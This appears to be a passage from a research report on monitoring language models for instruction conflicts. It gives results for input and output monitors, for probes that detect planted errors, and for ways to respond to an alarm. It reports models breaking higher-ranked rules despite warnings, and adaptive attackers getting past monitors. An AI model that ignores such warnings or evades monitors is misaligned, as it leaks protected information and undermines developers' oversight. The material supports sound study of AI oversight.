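Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, both run by the same model that answers the user. The input monitor is a second run that checks the conversation while the first run is writing its answer. If it reports a conflict, the system discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the completed draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite the draft if it breaks one.

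The table shows how often each monitor detected a conflict between the instructions and how often it warned of one when the instructions were compatible.

| Model and type of instruction | Input monitor, conflicts detected | Input monitor, unnecessary warnings | Output monitor, conflicts detected | Output monitor, unnecessary warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, formatting | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
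| Claude Sonnet 4.6, formatting | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, formatting | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, protected information | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, protected information | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3, protected information | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The figures for unnecessary warnings exclude alarms that a judge model considered defensible, so the monitors may have raised more alarms on compatible instructions than the table shows.

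The output monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. A fixed reminder to follow the higher-ranked instruction also reduced violations sharply, so part of this gain doesn't require a monitor. Results on protected information were mixed. Claude's monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

The monitors also slowed responses to requests without a conflict. Gemma's median response time rose from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the input monitor and 69.4 with the output monitor. Its success rate on these requests fell by about half a percentage point or less.

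Detecting a conflict didn't always prevent the violation. In a harder test, an attacker model revised its request after each failure. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. Across the models, the input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so in these cases the answering model had usually broken the rule despite an explicit warning. The output monitor flagged a much smaller share of the attacks that succeeded when it was used, because it often accepted the bad draft.

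Neither monitor is designed to tell the user about the conflict, and the rewriting prompt includes an instruction to give the revised response without an explanation. Leaving the conflict unmentioned is reasonable when the developer's instruction outranks the user's, but it means that a successful monitor corrects how the conflict was resolved while the response still doesn't mention it.

### An alarm that doesn't predict a wrong answer

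A probe could raise an alarm using the activations from a single run, without a second model call. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether such an alarm is useful once it goes off. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 traces from them. In 900 of the traces, they planted a wrong answer in an earlier step, as if the model had written it. For example, a step might contain 3 + 3 where the problem required 3 × 3. The planted number contradicted the problem's figures, and any later steps they supplied built on it.

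The researchers trained probes on five model variants with three to eight billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B with and without a reasoning mode. The best probes separated corrupted traces from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997, while the best signals from token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. But the probes did no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that how long a probe's alarm persisted from step to step would predict this, but it didn't.

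The wording of the traces didn't help. Each model without the reasoning mode produced 258 traces and hedged in none of them. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, the models nearly always gave a very high or very low one, and answers rated very high were wrong about as often as those rated very low.

The probes' failure to predict wrong answers is not very surprising. They had learned to tell corrupted traces from clean ones, but this test compared corrupted traces only with each other, so all of them should have scored high. A probe trained directly on which answers go wrong might do better. There were also few additional failures to predict, because most of the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems and the planted errors lowered this by a few percentage points. Still, the result shows that an overseer can't treat a high conflict score as a high probability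 of error.

Detecting the corruption may also have been fairly easy. A probe that averaged the input vectors before the first layer, where they depend only on which tokens are in the text, reached about 0.91. But probes trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, even when the planted number was off by only one, so they hadn't just learned features specific to each error type. A calculator would also have caught the planted errors, so it is again unclear what activations add to the text.

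Goel and colleagues then compared three responses to an alarm. The table adds up their results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted traces.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Write the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four versions of the current step and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

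According to the abstract of Goel and colleagues' paper, telling the model to recheck broke about as many answers as it rescued, but the paper's results show no change at all. Choosing among samples rescued four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B. It rarely did harm, but it took roughly ten times as much computing. On Qwen2.5-3B, rewriting the previous step had a larger net gain than choosing among samples, five answers against three. Goel and colleagues conclude that no single response is best, and that the choice should depend on the model and the type of error.

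The benefit of rewriting varied by type of error. When the planted error was a wrong unit, rewriting corrected seven answers and made one correct answer wrong. When the error was a percentage mistake, it corrected two and made four wrong. With 9 to 16 traces per type, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Rewriting also reduced the share of traces that set off the alarm from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy improved little. An overseer who judged rewriting by whether the alarm stopped would greatly overestimate how many answers it had fixed.

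### How many alarms are real

All 65 traces in that comparison contained an error. In ordinary use most answers wouldn't, so false alarms matter much more. If a share $\pi$ of answers hide a conflict, and a detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 500 of 10,000 answers (5%) hide a conflict, a detector that catches 90% of those 500 raises 450 correct alarms. If it also flags 10% of the other 9,500 answers, it raises 950 false alarms, so only 32% of its 1,400 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4.7%.

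The monitors tested by Kariyappa and Suh show how much the rate of unnecessary warnings matters. If 5% of inputs again contained conflicts, Gemma's input monitor for formatting rules would raise about 498 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so 96% of its alarms would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6's monitor detects nearly as many conflicts, but its rate of unnecessary warnings is 12.2%, so only 30% of its alarms would be correct.

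A second check can raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 450 real alarms and 10% of the 950 false ones. Of the 500 alarms left, 405 (81%) are real, but another 45 conflicts are missed. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. Two checks by the same model probably tend to be wrong on the same answers, so the gain would be smaller.

False alarms also affect whether a response to an alarm is worth using. Rewriting the previous step gave five more correct answers on 65 corrupted traces. At that rate, it would give about 35 more on the 450 real alarms. A net loss of 35 correct answers among the 950 false alarms, less than 4% of them, would cancel that gain. Goel and colleagues don't report how rewriting affects answers without a planted error.

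### Choosing a response

Disclosure works well when documents contradict each other. For the bridge, the system can quote the sentences that give 1931 and 1934 and let the user decide which source to trust. Requiring both quotations also protects against false alarms, because the system won't find two contradictory sentences if the documents agree. Steering the model towards disclosure lacks this protection and may make it report a conflict where none exists. The tool case also calls for disclosure, and the model could have reported that the tool returned 492 but its own calculation gave 491.

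Asking the user makes most sense when two of the user's own instructions conflict, as with the email of five or ten sentences, because only the user can choose between them. But the added prompt in *ConInstruct* made models ask many needless questions. An agent could ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the email. For a draft, it could pick a length and mention the choice in one line.

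If the system message outranks the user's request, the model should usually follow the system message, and an output monitor can help enforce this. The user may only need to know that the system can't do what they asked, since a fuller explanation could reveal a confidential rule. The developer needs the details, so a log entry is often more useful than a message in the chat.

Resampling is useful mainly for checking an alarm. If the answers split between 1931 and 1934, that would give the alarm some support, but ten identical answers wouldn't rule out a conflict. Resampling is a poor way to correct a memorised answer, which may recur, as 48 did for the triangle's area. Recalculating the area with a separate program would be more reliable.

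Some conflicts need human review, such as two medical documents that recommend different doses, or signs that an agent is acting against a known limit. The main constraint is people's time. If each of the 1,400 alarms took five minutes to check, the work would take about 117 hours, or 16 minutes per real conflict. That might be acceptable for medical doses but not for the years in which bridges opened, so a system would normally run a quicker check first and send people only the cases it leaves unresolved.

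Often the best response to an alarm is to leave the answer unchanged. If the user asked who designed the bridge, a disagreement about its opening year doesn't matter. The system can still record the alarm. If a reviewer checked 100 of the 1,400 alarms at random, about 32 should be real conflicts. A count of 5 would mean that conflicts are rarer or the detector is worse than assumed. Responding automatically to every alarm would then mostly change answers with no hidden conflict.
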